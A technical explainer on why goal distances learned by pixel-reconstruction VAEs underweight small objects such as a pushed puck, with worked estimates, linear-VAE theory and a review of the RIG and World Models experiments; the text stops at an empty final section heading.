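# Why goal distances learned by image reconstruction neglect small objects

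## Goal images, autoencoders and latent distances

In robot learning, a goal image is a picture of a desired outcome that a person gives a robot in place of a hand-written reward. To make the scene in front of its camera match the picture, the robot needs a measure of how far apart the two are. A common approach is to pass both images through an encoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short vector, and measure the distance between the two vectors. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found that when the encoder is trained on pixel-by-pixel image reconstruction, a small object covers so few pixels that its position may barely affect the distance, even if moving that object is the whole task.

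In a typical scene, a robot arm must move a small puck across a table to the position shown in a photograph. For example, a person puts the puck in the far left corner by hand, photographs it, moves it back to the middle and gives the robot the photograph. Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) built this scene in simulation and in the laboratory for *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, using a Sawyer, an industrial robot arm with seven joints. The robot's only input was the camera image, with no sensor reporting the puck's position.

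### Rewards that take a goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a single number. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected return,

$$R_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i\Big],$$

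where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also train a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

An ordinary policy serves one task, so a robot that must push the puck to the left corner today and to the right corner tomorrow would need two rewards, two value functions and two policies. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives all three the goal $g$ as an input, as $r(s,g)$, $Q(s,a,g)$ and $\pi(s,g)$, so that one set of networks covers every target position on the table. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. Horde (2011) kept a separate value function for each goal but updated all of them from the same experience. Universal value function approximators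 (2015) replaced these with one network that takes the goal as an input and can generalise to new goals.

Training pushes $Q(s,a,g)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g)$, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the state that followed the action. Because the goal is only an input, one recorded arm movement can train $Q$ for any number of goals, if the algorithm can compute each goal's reward afterwards.

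If the puck's coordinates are known, that reward can be minus the distance in centimetres between the puck and its target. A cruder version gives −1 at every step until the puck is within some tolerance of the target. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found the crude version too sparse to work well by itself. An arm that never touches the puck gets −1 at every step, so its experience doesn't show which movements were better. They therefore relabelled failed attempts with a place the puck did reach, as if it had been the goal.

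Both rewards require someone to choose what the goal consists of and how to measure distance to it. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists these choices as the main challenges of goal-conditioned learning, because they often require task-specific knowledge. Coordinates also require a tracker or detector for every object. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) calls hand-specified rewards for arbitrary manipulation skills "very cumbersome".

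A goal image avoids most of this. Anyone who can arrange the objects and take a photo can set a task. An image can also handle a changing number of objects, which a list of coordinates cannot. The 2018 paper points out that an image has the same number of pixels whether the table holds no puck, one or two.

Goal images are convenient, but *RoboCat* (2023) observes that they contain much that is irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting or the positions of distracting objects. In the puck scene, the image also shows where the arm was when the photograph was taken, and nothing in it marks the puck as the part that matters.

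The robot still needs a distance between the current camera image and the photograph. Nair and colleagues judged the Euclidean distance between pixel values a poor reward because similar arrangements of the world can produce very different images. Once the puck in one image no longer overlaps the puck in the other, pushing it further away barely changes the pixel error. The researchers hoped that distances in a learned latent space would better reflect how similar two situations are, and so give a reward that rises steadily as the robot makes progress.

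### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code $z$, typically a few dozen numbers or fewer, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. The latent space is the set of all such codes. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which adds noise to the code and uses a penalty to keep codes close to a fixed distribution. A training step on one photograph $x$ of the table runs as follows.

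1. The encoder outputs two numbers for each latent dimension $j$, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Together they define a bell curve $q(z|x)$ over codes for this photograph.
2. The algorithm draws a code from it, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, with $\epsilon_j$ taken from a standard normal distribution. Writing the draw this way keeps the randomness outside the networks, so training can compute how a change in $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ would have changed the result.
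3. The decoder turns $z$ into a prediction for every pixel, which defines a probability $p(x|z)$ for the original photograph.
4. Training adjusts both networks to increase

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is the prior, a standard normal distribution that never changes.

Ideally, training would maximize the probability $p(x)$ that the model assigns to real photographs, but computing $p(x)$ requires adding up the contributions of all possible codes, which is intractable for networks of this kind. Training uses the objective $\mathcal{L}(x)$ instead. Kingma and Welling showed that with $\beta = 1$, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ never exceeds $\log p(x)$, so raising it raises a lower bound on $\log p(x)$.

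The left-hand term measures reconstruction. If the decoder's prediction for each pixel is the centre of a Gaussian with fixed variance $v$, then

$$\log p(x|z) = -\frac{1}{2v}\sum_{k}(x_k - \hat{x}_k)^2 + \text{constant},$$

with $k$ running over pixels and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt image. Maximising the term therefore means minimising the summed squared error, the reconstruction loss. Nair and colleagues used a different decoder distribution, which yields a cross-entropy error in place of the squared one, but it is again a sum over pixels in which every pixel has equal weight.

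The right-hand term, the KL term, compares the code's bell curve with the prior. For Gaussians it has a closed form:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\big).$$

A dimension with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image adds nothing to this sum and carries no information, because the decoder receives pure noise from it. Such a dimension has collapsed to the prior. An active dimension carries information about the image and adds to the sum. With $\mu_j = 1$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$, for example, it adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is a unit of information, roughly 1.44 bits). Training keeps a dimension active only if its information improves reconstruction by more than the dimension adds to the sum.

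The number $\beta$ multiplies the KL term. At $\beta = 1$ the objective is the original VAE's, and at $\beta = 5$, the value Nair and colleagues chose, the dimension in the example has to improve the reconstruction term by about 11.5 instead of 2.3. For a Gaussian decoder with assumed pixel variance $v$, multiplying the objective by $-2v$ gives a loss equal to the squared error plus $2v\beta$ times the KL term. Raising $\beta$ therefore has the same effect on training as raising $v$, which *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) also mentions. With either change, pixel errors have to be larger before the model uses latent capacity to reduce them.

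A higher $\beta$ lowers image quality but improves the layout of the latent space. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, treat the KL term as an upper bound on the information that the code can transmit about an image. When this bound is low, the bell curves of different images overlap, and the decoder sometimes receives a code that fits a neighbouring image better than the right one. This mistake increases the reconstruction error least when the two images look almost the same, so training places images that look alike next to each other.

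They demonstrated this on images of a single blurred blob at different places on a black canvas. With $\beta = 1$, the VAE spread the blob's horizontal and vertical position over four latent dimensions, and at certain points a tiny change in the code made the reconstructed blob jump. With $\beta = 150$, the model used two dimensions, and small steps along either one moved the blob by small amounts. In that space, the distance between two codes should grow with the distance between the two blobs. A reward for pushing objects needs this property, which raw pixel error lacks. However, nothing except the blob changed between images.

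### Distance in the latent space

The latent distance puts these pieces together. Nair and colleagues take the encoder's mean vector as the code, $e(s) = \mu(s)$, and define the reward as

$$r(s,g) = -\|e(s) - e(g)\|.$$

The reward is zero when the two codes coincide and falls as they move apart. Weighting each dimension by the encoder's precision, $1/\sigma_j^2$, would make the reward favour states under which the goal's code is probable, but the unweighted distance performed better in practice. With the unweighted distance, a difference of 0.5 counts the same in every dimension, whatever that dimension describes.

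The latent distance can be used to train a policy. In RIG, a 2018 method, the policy $\pi(z, z_g)$ and the value function $Q(z, a, z_g)$ receive the current state and the goal only as codes, and the reward is computed from the same codes. A feature of the scene that is missing from the code is therefore missing from both the reward and the policy's input. Rewards of this type are still used with other encoders. *120 Minutes and a Laptop* (2026) trains a policy to find its way to a photographed place, with a reward that depends on the average cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors) between the goal's representation and those of the last four camera images.

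The other use is planning, which requires a world model, a learned model that predicts how the latent code changes with the agent's actions. In *Embed to Control*, Watter, Springenberg and colleagues (2015) trained a VAE-family model with locally linear latent dynamics, so that standard control methods could work from raw images. The best-known version is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), in which a VAE compresses each frame, a memory predicts future codes and a small controller acts on both. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Ha and Schmidhuber could train policies entirely inside the model's generated environment and then transfer them to the real task.

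A planner that has a goal image does not need a trained policy. *Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The encoder turns the current and goal images into codes, the planner proposes many action sequences, and the world model predicts the final code $\hat{z}_T$ for each. A sequence's cost is $\|\hat{z}_T - z_g\|^2$, where $z_g$ is the goal image's code. The cross-entropy method searches for the lowest-cost sequence by sampling candidates, keeping the best and sampling again around them. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran and colleagues, 2025) plans for a robot in the same way, but with absolute instead of squared differences, and the robot executes only the first action before it plans again. This approach is attractive because a user can change the goal image without training a new reward predictor, as Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) explain in *Learning Latent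 Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*.

Both uses depend heavily on one number, which can fail in more than one way. Mylonas and Spyropoulos studied a ball that must pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. Their encoder had never been trained for the task, and its latent distance could favour a spot just across the wall from the goal. Planning with that distance succeeded in 27 of 50 trials. After they fitted a small correction to the distance, without changing the encoder, world model or planner, it succeeded in 49. The original distance did depend on the ball's position, but a small distance did not mean a short route to the goal.

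In one of Hara and Suzuki's tasks, a robot stacks cubes, and success requires the hand to be within 2 cm of its place in the goal image and the cube within 4 cm. When they estimated the hand's position from the code by linear regression, the median error was 3.2 cm, so the code was too coarse for the 2 cm requirement. An extra training term for the hand's position cut the error to 0.14 cm but did not significantly change the success rate, which was 30.1% without the term. Supervising the hand and the cube together raised the rate by about five percentage points. Part of the explanation may be that, as Hara and Suzuki stress, their training term makes a position readable from the code but does not control how much a change in that position changes the distance, so a position can be in the code and still have little effect on the distance.

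For the puck scene the point fits in one line. Suppose, as a simplification, that some latent dimensions follow the arm and others follow the puck. Then

$$\|e(s)-e(g)\|^2 = \|\Delta z_{\text{arm}}\|^2 + \|\Delta z_{\text{puck}}\|^2 .$$

The VAE's training determines the relative size of the arm's and the puck's terms in the latent distance. It trades reconstruction against the KL term over images of the table, and no part of that objective refers to the task. If the puck's term is close to zero, the arm can collect nearly the full reward by copying its own pose from the goal photograph, without moving the puck. We therefore need to know which parts of the scene the distance measures before trusting it as a reward or a planning cost.

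## Why a pixel loss gives small objects little of the latent code

A simplified version of the puck scene is enough to estimate the size of the puck's term. Suppose each camera frame has 64 by 64 pixels (4,096), with black pixels set to 0 and white pixels set to 1. The background is black, a white arm covers 600 pixels, and a white puck covers 20. These areas are invented for the example.

### The arm and the puck in pixels

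When the puck is in the wrong place, 20 pixels are white where the goal image is black and another 20 are black where the goal image is white, so the puck adds 40 to the squared pixel distance. An arm that doesn't overlap its position in the goal image adds 1,200, which is 30 times as much because the arm covers 30 times as many pixels.

When both the arm and the puck are out of place, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{1240} \approx 35.2$. If the arm matches its pose in the goal image and leaves the puck alone, the distance falls to $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, so the arm gets 82% of the available reward without doing the task. If the puck reaches its target while the arm is still out of place, the distance only falls to 34.6. The puck's contribution to the squared distance also scales with the square of its contrast with the table, so a grey puck that differs from the table by 0.5 adds 10 instead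 of 40.

Ordinary photographs have the same imbalance. Gupta, Singh and Shrivastava (2020), in *PatchVAE*, point out that a squared-error loss gives every region equal importance, even though small regions such as faces and wheels arguably matter more than large ones such as sky and walls.

A VAE's encoder doesn't preserve pixel distances, so the latent distance need not have the same 30 to 1 proportions. Training determines whether the code contains the puck at all, and the KL term then rescales whatever the code contains.

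### When the code contains the puck

Training a VAE is a form of lossy compression. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues, 2026) applies rate-distortion theory to VAEs. In this theory's terms, the KL term is the rate, or the information stored about each image, and the reconstruction error is the distortion. A feature of the scene enters the code if it reduces the distortion by more than $\beta$ times the rate it uses.

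Suppose the puck is equally likely to be at any of 256 places, and the decoder has variance $v = 1$. If the code carries no information about the puck, the decoder's best prediction is the average image, in which the puck is a faint blur. The squared error is then about 20, the puck's area in pixels. The Gaussian reconstruction term divides this by $2v$, so leaving the puck out adds about 10 nats to the loss. Encoding the puck's position takes $\ln 256 \approx 5.5$ nats, which the objective multiplies by $\beta$.

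At $\beta = 1$, encoding the puck's position adds 5.5 nats to the loss and leaving it out adds 10, so the VAE encodes it. At $\beta = 5$, encoding it adds 27.7 nats, so the VAE leaves it out. The two penalties are equal at $\beta \approx 1.8$. Leaving out the arm adds 300 nats, so if the arm also has 256 possible poses, the VAE encodes it until $\beta$ reaches about 54.

This is a rough estimate. The arm covers a seventh of the frame, so the average image already predicts part of it, and if the arm visits all regions equally often, its limit falls to about 46. Encoding an arm with 65,536 distinguishable poses would take 11 nats, which would halve the original limit to 27. Either way, the arm's limit stays far above the puck's. At a contrast of 0.5, leaving out the puck adds only 2.5 nats to the reconstruction loss, so the VAE drops it even at $\beta = 1$.

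Knowing a small object's approximate position is also nearly useless for reconstruction. Suppose the code specifies only which sixteenth of the frame contains the puck. This takes 2.8 nats, but the decoder still has to spread a faint blur over 256 pixels, and the reconstruction term improves by less than 1 nat. The code has to locate the puck to within about one puck width before the error falls much. For the arm, a rough position already gets many pixels right.

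The choice of pixel error also affects whether small objects are encoded. Nair and colleagues trained with $\beta = 5$, but with a cross-entropy loss. For pixel values between 0 and 1, predicting $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$ adds at least $2(x-\hat{x})^2$ to the cross-entropy, by Pinsker's inequality. The Gaussian loss with $v = 1$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\hat{x})^2$, at most a quarter as much. With cross-entropy, leaving out the puck in this example adds at least 40 nats, so the latent code still encodes it up to $\beta \approx 7$ or beyond. Without knowing the loss, $\beta$ is therefore a poor guide to whether small objects are encoded.

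### The exact threshold for a linear VAE

The estimate above treats the puck's position as an item on a list, but a VAE uses continuous codes. If the encoder and decoder are linear, the problem has an exact solution in terms of principal components. Each principal component is a fixed pattern of pixel changes along which the training images vary. Its variance $\lambda$ is the average squared distance of the images from the mean image along that pattern.

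For a Gaussian quantity with variance $\lambda$, a code that carries $R$ nats can reduce the expected squared error to $\lambda e^{-2R}$ and no further. The loss for one component is therefore

$$\frac{\lambda e^{-2R}}{2v} + \beta R .$$

At $R = 0$ its slope is $\beta - \lambda/v$. If $\lambda \le \beta v$, the slope is zero or positive there and positive everywhere beyond, so storing any information makes the loss worse. If $\lambda > \beta v$, the minimum lies at

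$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\lambda}{\beta v},$$

and the error that remains is exactly $\beta v$. The component is active only if its variance exceeds this threshold, and coding it removes only the part of the variance above the threshold. Because the remaining error is the same in every active component, information theorists call the solution water-filling.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, proved that a linear VAE reaches this solution at its global optimum. ELBO, the evidence lower bound, is the usual name for the VAE objective $\mathcal{L}(x)$. They worked with probabilistic PCA, a model in which an image is a linear function of a Gaussian code plus independent noise of variance $v$ in every pixel. Their results are for $\beta = 1$, but for a fixed decoder variance the general case only requires replacing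 $v$ with $\beta v$. The decoder's column for component $j$ then has length $\sqrt{\lambda_j - \beta v}$, and the encoder computes

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_j - \beta v}}{\lambda_j}\, a_j, \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \frac{\beta v}{\lambda_j},$$

where $a_j$ is the image's coordinate along the component. Since $a_j$ has variance $\lambda_j$, the variance of the code's mean over the dataset is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j) = 1 - \frac{\beta v}{\lambda_j}.$$

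Other analyses of linear VAEs support this result. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) gives the same condition, that a component collapses when $\beta$ times the decoder variance is at least its eigenvalue. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs* (2023) derives the same encoder and decoder gains for data made of a signal plus noise, with collapse when $\beta$ reaches the sum of the signal and noise variances. In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023), the collapsed solution is the only stable end point of training beyond the threshold, so longer training would not recover the component.

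Researchers often blame the KL term for collapse, but the cause is a fixed decoder variance that is too large. Lucas and colleagues showed that in the linear case the VAE objective adds no local maxima to those of the probabilistic PCA likelihood. When the decoder variance is too large, the model assigns a higher probability to an unusual pixel being noise, so it treats a puck whose components lie below the threshold as noise.

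### From pixel area to latent distance

By the formula, latent distance in a VAE is not generally proportional to pixel area. The VAE divides each coordinate $a_j$ by roughly $\sqrt{\lambda_j}$ when the component is far above the threshold, so every such dimension has a variance close to 1. Latent distance is proportional to pixel area in a code that uses the coordinates directly, as ordinary PCA does, because such a code preserves pixel distances within the components it keeps.

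Suppose that each component of the arm's motion has variance 30 and each component of the puck's has variance 1, in keeping with their areas. Suppose also that the arm has six such components, because it can bend as well as move, and the puck has two. The table gives the variance of the code's mean for one arm component and one puck component, and the puck's share of the average squared distance between two unrelated images.

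| Code | Arm component ($\lambda = 30$) | Puck component ($\lambda = 1$) | Puck's share of squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, pixel distances preserved | 30 | 1 | 1.1% |
| VAE, $\beta v = 0.1$ | 0.997 | 0.90 | 23% |
| VAE, $\beta v = 0.8$ | 0.973 | 0.20 | 6.4% |
| VAE, $\beta v = 2$ | 0.933 | 0 | 0% |

At a threshold of 0.1, the puck's dimensions vary almost as much as the arm's, but its share is only 23% because the arm has six dimensions and the puck has two. If the arm also had two, the puck's share would be 47%. At 0.8, the code still includes the puck, but the KL term has shrunk its dimensions to a fifth of their full variance, so the puck barely affects the distance. At 2, the puck affects neither the distance nor the policy's input.

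A large object thus dominates a VAE's latent distance when the smaller one is below the threshold or only just above it, or when the large one has more independent ways to move. Having too few latent dimensions can also exclude a small object. A linear VAE with $k$ dimensions keeps the $k$ components with the largest variance, so if the arm, its shadow and the lighting produce $k$ components larger than the puck's, the puck's are left out however low the threshold is.

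The evening-out applies only to the means. The posterior variances $\beta v/\lambda$ still differ greatly, at 0.003 for the arm and 0.1 for the puck at the lowest threshold. Nair and colleagues tried a precision-weighted reward, which divides each squared difference by $\sigma_j^2$. In the linear model, this weighting gives an arm component a variance of 299 and a puck component a variance of 9. Their ratio, 33, is slightly larger than the ratio in the pixels, which may be one reason the unweighted distance worked better.

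Training time may widen the gap. In an analysis by Lucas and colleagues, when a small amount of a missing component enters the decoder near the collapsed solution, the gradient that makes it grow is proportional to $\lambda/\beta v - 1$. With a threshold of 0.8, this is 36.5 for the arm's components and 0.25 for the puck's, so the puck's start to grow about 146 times more slowly. A short training run could end before the puck appears, even though the optimal code contains it.

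### Summing, averaging and learning the variance

The threshold depends partly on whether the code sums the squared error over pixels or averages it, which papers sometimes don't report. Averaging over the 4,096 pixels of the example without rescaling the KL term has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 4,096. Leaving out the arm then adds only $300/4096 \approx 0.07$ to the reconstruction loss, far less than the 5.5 nats needed to encode its pose, so at a nominal $\beta$ of 1 the VAE drops both the arm and the puck. It encodes the arm only when $\beta$ is below about 0.013, and the puck only when $\beta$ is below 0.0004.

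Doubling the width and height of the frame gives the puck 80 pixels. With a summed loss, leaving the puck out then adds 40 nats to the loss instead of 10, while encoding its position to within the same number of pixels takes only 1.4 more nats. With an averaged loss, leaving it out adds the same amount at either frame size. Two published values of $\beta$ are therefore comparable only if the frame size and the form of the loss are the same.

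Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix the decoder variance at 1, but it can be learned instead. *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* (Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine, 2020) compares ways to learn the variance, which then automatically determines how much information the code retains, and proposes computing it analytically. The best variance is the current mean squared error per pixel, so as reconstruction improves, both the variance and the threshold fall.

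If everything except the puck is reconstructed perfectly, the mean squared error is $20/4096 \approx 0.005$, and the threshold falls from $\beta$ to $0.005\beta$. At $v = 0.005$, leaving the puck out adds about 2,000 nats to the loss. In practice, other errors keep the variance higher. Camera noise with a variance of 0.01 per pixel would triple it, and blurred edges of the arm would add more. A lower threshold also admits shadows, textures and other small effects, which then compete with the puck for the available dimensions.

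Evidence from robot scenes is encouraging but indirect. In *Bridging Language, Vision and Action*, Sejnova, Vavrecka and Stepanova (2024) trained VAEs on instructions, recorded arm movements and 64 by 64 images of a simulated robot arm with an apple, a lemon or a bar of soap. On 34 datasets, they compared a plain mean squared error loss with one that computes the variance analytically, and they report performance gains of up to 55% with the second. But they used the second loss for the instructions and movements as well as the images, so the gain does not show that the image code represented the objects better.

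*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* proves that a linear VAE can still lose components to collapse when its variance is learned. For instance, every dimension can collapse at $\beta = 1$ if all components have equal variance.

### Limits of the linear model

The linear model overstates how easily a VAE loses a small object that travels far. The images of the puck at its 256 places barely overlap, so a linear code cannot express "the same puck, further left" by changing one number. Ignoring the overlap, the puck's total variance of about 20 is spread over 255 components with a variance of about 0.08 each. At $\beta v = 1$ a linear VAE discards all of them, although the position is worth storing by the estimate of 10 nats gained for 5.5 nats of code. A deep encoder can describe the position with two numbers, as the VAE trained by Burgess and colleagues did with its single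 blob.

Experiments on deep VAEs support the general role of the threshold but not its exact form. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on handwritten digits and counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term stayed below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of images. With the decoder variance fixed at 10, 90% of dimensions collapsed, compared with 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1, and none at 0.01. They applied a logistic transform to the pixels before training, so these variances are not on the 0 to 1 scale of the arm-and-puck example.

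The pattern was less regular on 64 by 64 photographs of faces, with 500 latent dimensions. The share of collapsed dimensions fell from 81% at a variance of 10 to 3% at 1, rose to 33% at 0.1, and reached zero at 0.01, whereas the linear theory predicts a steady decrease as the variance shrinks. When the researchers let the variance adapt during training on the digits, it settled between 1.18 and 1.32 for all starting values from 0.001 to 10. Similar final variances should have produced similar codes, but the share of collapsed dimensions ranged from 17% to 74%. The researchers concluded that deep VAEs can get stuck in local optima that the linear theory does not contain.

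A common remedy is to start with $\beta$ near zero and raise it gradually. Lucas and colleagues found that, with a fixed variance, this reduced collapse early on, but the dimensions collapsed again once $\beta$ reached 1. Combining the schedule with a learned variance worked better because the variance could fall while the KL penalty was weak.

These counts don't show what a VAE uses its dimensions for. To test how a pixel loss distributes information, Strano and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the total KL term at a chosen value. They then replaced part of the squared pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares two images through the features of a pretrained network. At every chosen value, giving the pixel error more weight made the VAE concentrate its precision more in a few dimensions, though the effect was small when the total was very low. The same happened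 on faces and on a varied set of small photographs.

They explain this with the water-filling formula. A few patterns account for most of the pixel variance in natural images, so a loss that weights all pixels equally directs the information to those patterns and leaves the other directions near the prior. They add that the formula is exact only for Gaussian data, a squared loss and a linear decoder, and that for deep encoders it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. None of their images contained a small object that a task depended on. Measuring how object size affects the code requires an experiment that varies the size and keeps the rest of the scene fixed.

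### Brick walls and road tiles

*World Models* gives an early example of this problem. Its VAEs were trained on 64 by 64 colour frames from two video games, using a squared pixel error and a KL term. In Car Racing, a car seen from above earns points for each track tile it visits. In the Doom task, the player dodges fireballs in a room with brick walls. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that the Doom VAE reproduced "unimportant detailed brick tile patterns on the side walls", while the Car Racing VAE failed to reproduce the task-relevant tiles on the road.

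The VAE that reproduced the wall patterns and the one that missed the road tiles were trained on different games, with codes of 64 numbers for Doom and 32 for Car Racing. Ha and Schmidhuber reported no error figures for the walls or the tiles, so their remark is an observation about reconstructed images, not an experimental result. The threshold is a plausible explanation, although nobody measured the pixel variance of either feature. A brick pattern covers a large area and changes many pixels when the player moves, whereas the boundaries between road tiles are thin and may have little contrast.

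Although the code lost the tiles, the complete agent averaged 906 points over 100 random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. Its controller learned from the game's score, and the code evidently kept enough of the road's shape for steering. An agent rewarded by latent distance has no separate score to correct for what the code leaves out.

Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the omission to unsupervised training, which uses no information about the task. They suggested training the VAE together with a model that predicts rewards, so that the VAE might learn to focus on the relevant parts of the image, but noted that it may then need retraining for every new task. This is a serious drawback with goal images, because the same encoder is supposed to work for any photograph a user takes.

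## RIG: practising on imagined goals

Reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG) relies on the kind of VAE that would be expected to neglect small objects. Its policies still pushed a real puck to within a few centimetres of its target on average, partly because the scene was simple.

### The algorithm

The robot receives no goal photographs while it trains. RIG draws goals from the VAE instead, and the robot practises reaching them.

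1. The arm moves around under a random exploration policy while the camera records images. Nair and colleagues used 100 images for a task in which the arm only had to reach a position, and 10,000 for each task with an object.
2. The VAE trains on these images.
3. RIG fits a normal distribution to the codes of the images, to use as the distribution of goals. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, include this step in their summary of RIG, whereas the original pseudocode samples goals from the VAE's prior.
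4. At the start of each episode, RIG draws a latent goal $z_g$ from this distribution.
5. At every time step, the encoder turns the camera image into a code $z$, and the arm carries out the action $\pi(z, z_g)$ plus some noise. RIG stores the step in a replay buffer, a record of past experience.
6. To train the value function, RIG takes a stored step and gives it a new goal. Half of these goals are fresh samples from the goal distribution, and the other half are codes of images from later in the same episode.
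7. RIG computes the latent-distance reward for the new goal and updates the value function and the policy.
8. Every few episodes, the VAE trains again on a mixture of the first images and those in the replay buffer, because a better policy reaches arrangements that random movements did not produce.

After training, a person supplies a goal photograph, the encoder turns it into $z_g$, and the policy treats it like an imagined goal.

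The relabelling in step 6 never requires an image of the goal. On the simulated pushing task, relabelling with an equal mix of sampled goals and later frames worked much better than using either source alone.

Step 3 matters if the code has collapsed dimensions. In such a dimension, the encoder's mean is 0 for every image, but a sample from the standard normal prior usually falls some distance from 0. With ten collapsed dimensions, a sampled goal would lie about 3 units away from every image the camera could record, and no action could remove that part of the distance. By comparison, two unrelated images typically differ by only about 2 units across two fully active dimensions. A fitted distribution avoids this problem because it has almost no spread in the collapsed dimensions.

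### One code for goals, policy and reward

RIG uses the same code to propose goals, to inform the policy and to compute the reward. If the code omits the puck, so do the imagined goals, the policy's input and the reward. The robot then practises arm poses and touches the puck only by accident.

Replacing the latent distance with the true distance between puck and target would repair only the reward, and a policy without the puck in its input would still fail. In a published review, a NIPS 2018 referee suggested running RIG with a hand-specified reward based on the true positions. Good results would have meant that the latent code encoded the puck. The same referee asked for a plot of the latent reward against the hand-specified one, which could have shown how closely the latent distance follows the puck. The published paper includes neither the experiment nor the plot.

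If the KL term has only shrunk the latent dimensions that encode the puck, it mostly harms the reward. A policy network can learn to amplify a weak input, and the puck's position still varies across goals sampled from the fitted distribution. But in the example with a threshold of 0.8, the puck accounted for only 6.4% of the average squared distance, so a policy would gain little reward by moving it.

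### Three rewards on the same task

The main test was Visual Pusher, a simulated Sawyer arm with one puck on a table. The hand moves only in a plane parallel to the table, and each action sets its velocity in that plane. Nair and colleagues kept everything else in RIG fixed and compared three rewards:

- the Euclidean latent distance, which is RIG's own reward;
- the precision-weighted latent distance, which the researchers call log probability;
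- the mean squared error between the pixels of the current image and those of the goal.

The latent distance clearly beat the log probability. The researchers suspect that very small encoder variances made some rewards extremely large, which made learning harder. The latent distance also led to faster learning than the pixel error. It matched or beat both alternatives in all three simulated environments in the supplement.

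This comparison doesn't settle whether the latent distance tracks the puck better than pixel error does. An imagined goal has no photograph, so the decoder had to generate an image from the latent goal to compute the pixel reward. If the latent code had omitted the puck, that image would have shown a faint blur in its place, and the pixel reward would also have been insensitive to the puck's position. The policy also received its input from the same encoder in all three cases.

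A separate baseline used latent distances in a plain autoencoder, which has no KL term, to compute its reward. The researchers report that these distances often did not produce meaningful behaviour, and they note that the autoencoder's training gives them no probabilistic meaning. The missing KL term may also matter because, without it, training doesn't even out the scales of the latent dimensions that encode the arm and the puck.

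### How well the puck was pushed

In the simulated experiments, the researchers measured how far the objects, including the arm, ended up from their goal positions. A policy that only aligned the arm would therefore earn partial credit. The amount depends on how far the arm and the puck can be from their goals. Pong and colleagues describe a version of Visual Pusher in which the hand's positions lie in a 10 by 10 cm box and the puck's in a 30 by 20 cm box. Two random points are on average 5.2 cm apart in the first box and 13.2 cm apart in the second. If the metric simply adds the two distances, aligning the arm and ignoring the puck reduces the average total from 18.4 to 13.2 cm, or by 28%.

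RIG probably did better than a policy that ignored the puck would have. Its results came close to those of an oracle, a policy trained with the true positions as input and reward. Ignoring the puck should have left RIG visibly behind a competent oracle. With two pucks on the table, RIG beat the oracle. The researchers think the oracle's reward had local minima there, so the oracle isn't always a strong baseline.

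A policy trained with RIG on two pucks also performed no worse when tested on scenes with none, one or two. This shows that a policy with image input can cope when objects are missing, but a scene without pucks tests only how well the policy moves the arm.

The real-robot evidence is better because it concerns the puck alone. In 15 test runs per method, the researchers measured by hand how far the puck ended up from its goal. The mean distance was 4.5 cm for RIG (standard deviation 2.5 cm) and 14.9 cm for the baseline (standard deviation 5.4 cm). The baseline used pixel error as its reward and received whole images as input, so it differed from RIG in more than the reward. RIG needed about 25,000 samples of real interaction to learn pushing and about 10,000, or roughly an hour, to learn to move the arm to a position.

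If the real puck had the same 30 by 20 cm range as in Pong and colleagues' simulation, an untouched puck would lie about 13 cm from a random goal. On that assumption, the baseline did no better than leaving the puck alone, and RIG cut the distance by about two thirds. The gap between the two methods is large compared with the spread across 15 runs, but that spread doesn't include variation from retraining the robot.

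The learning curve for real-world pushing is less informative because the researchers had no sensor for the puck's position during training and plotted the latent distance instead. That distance improved steadily, but it could have done so even if the policy had only learned to align the arm.

### Why the code kept the puck

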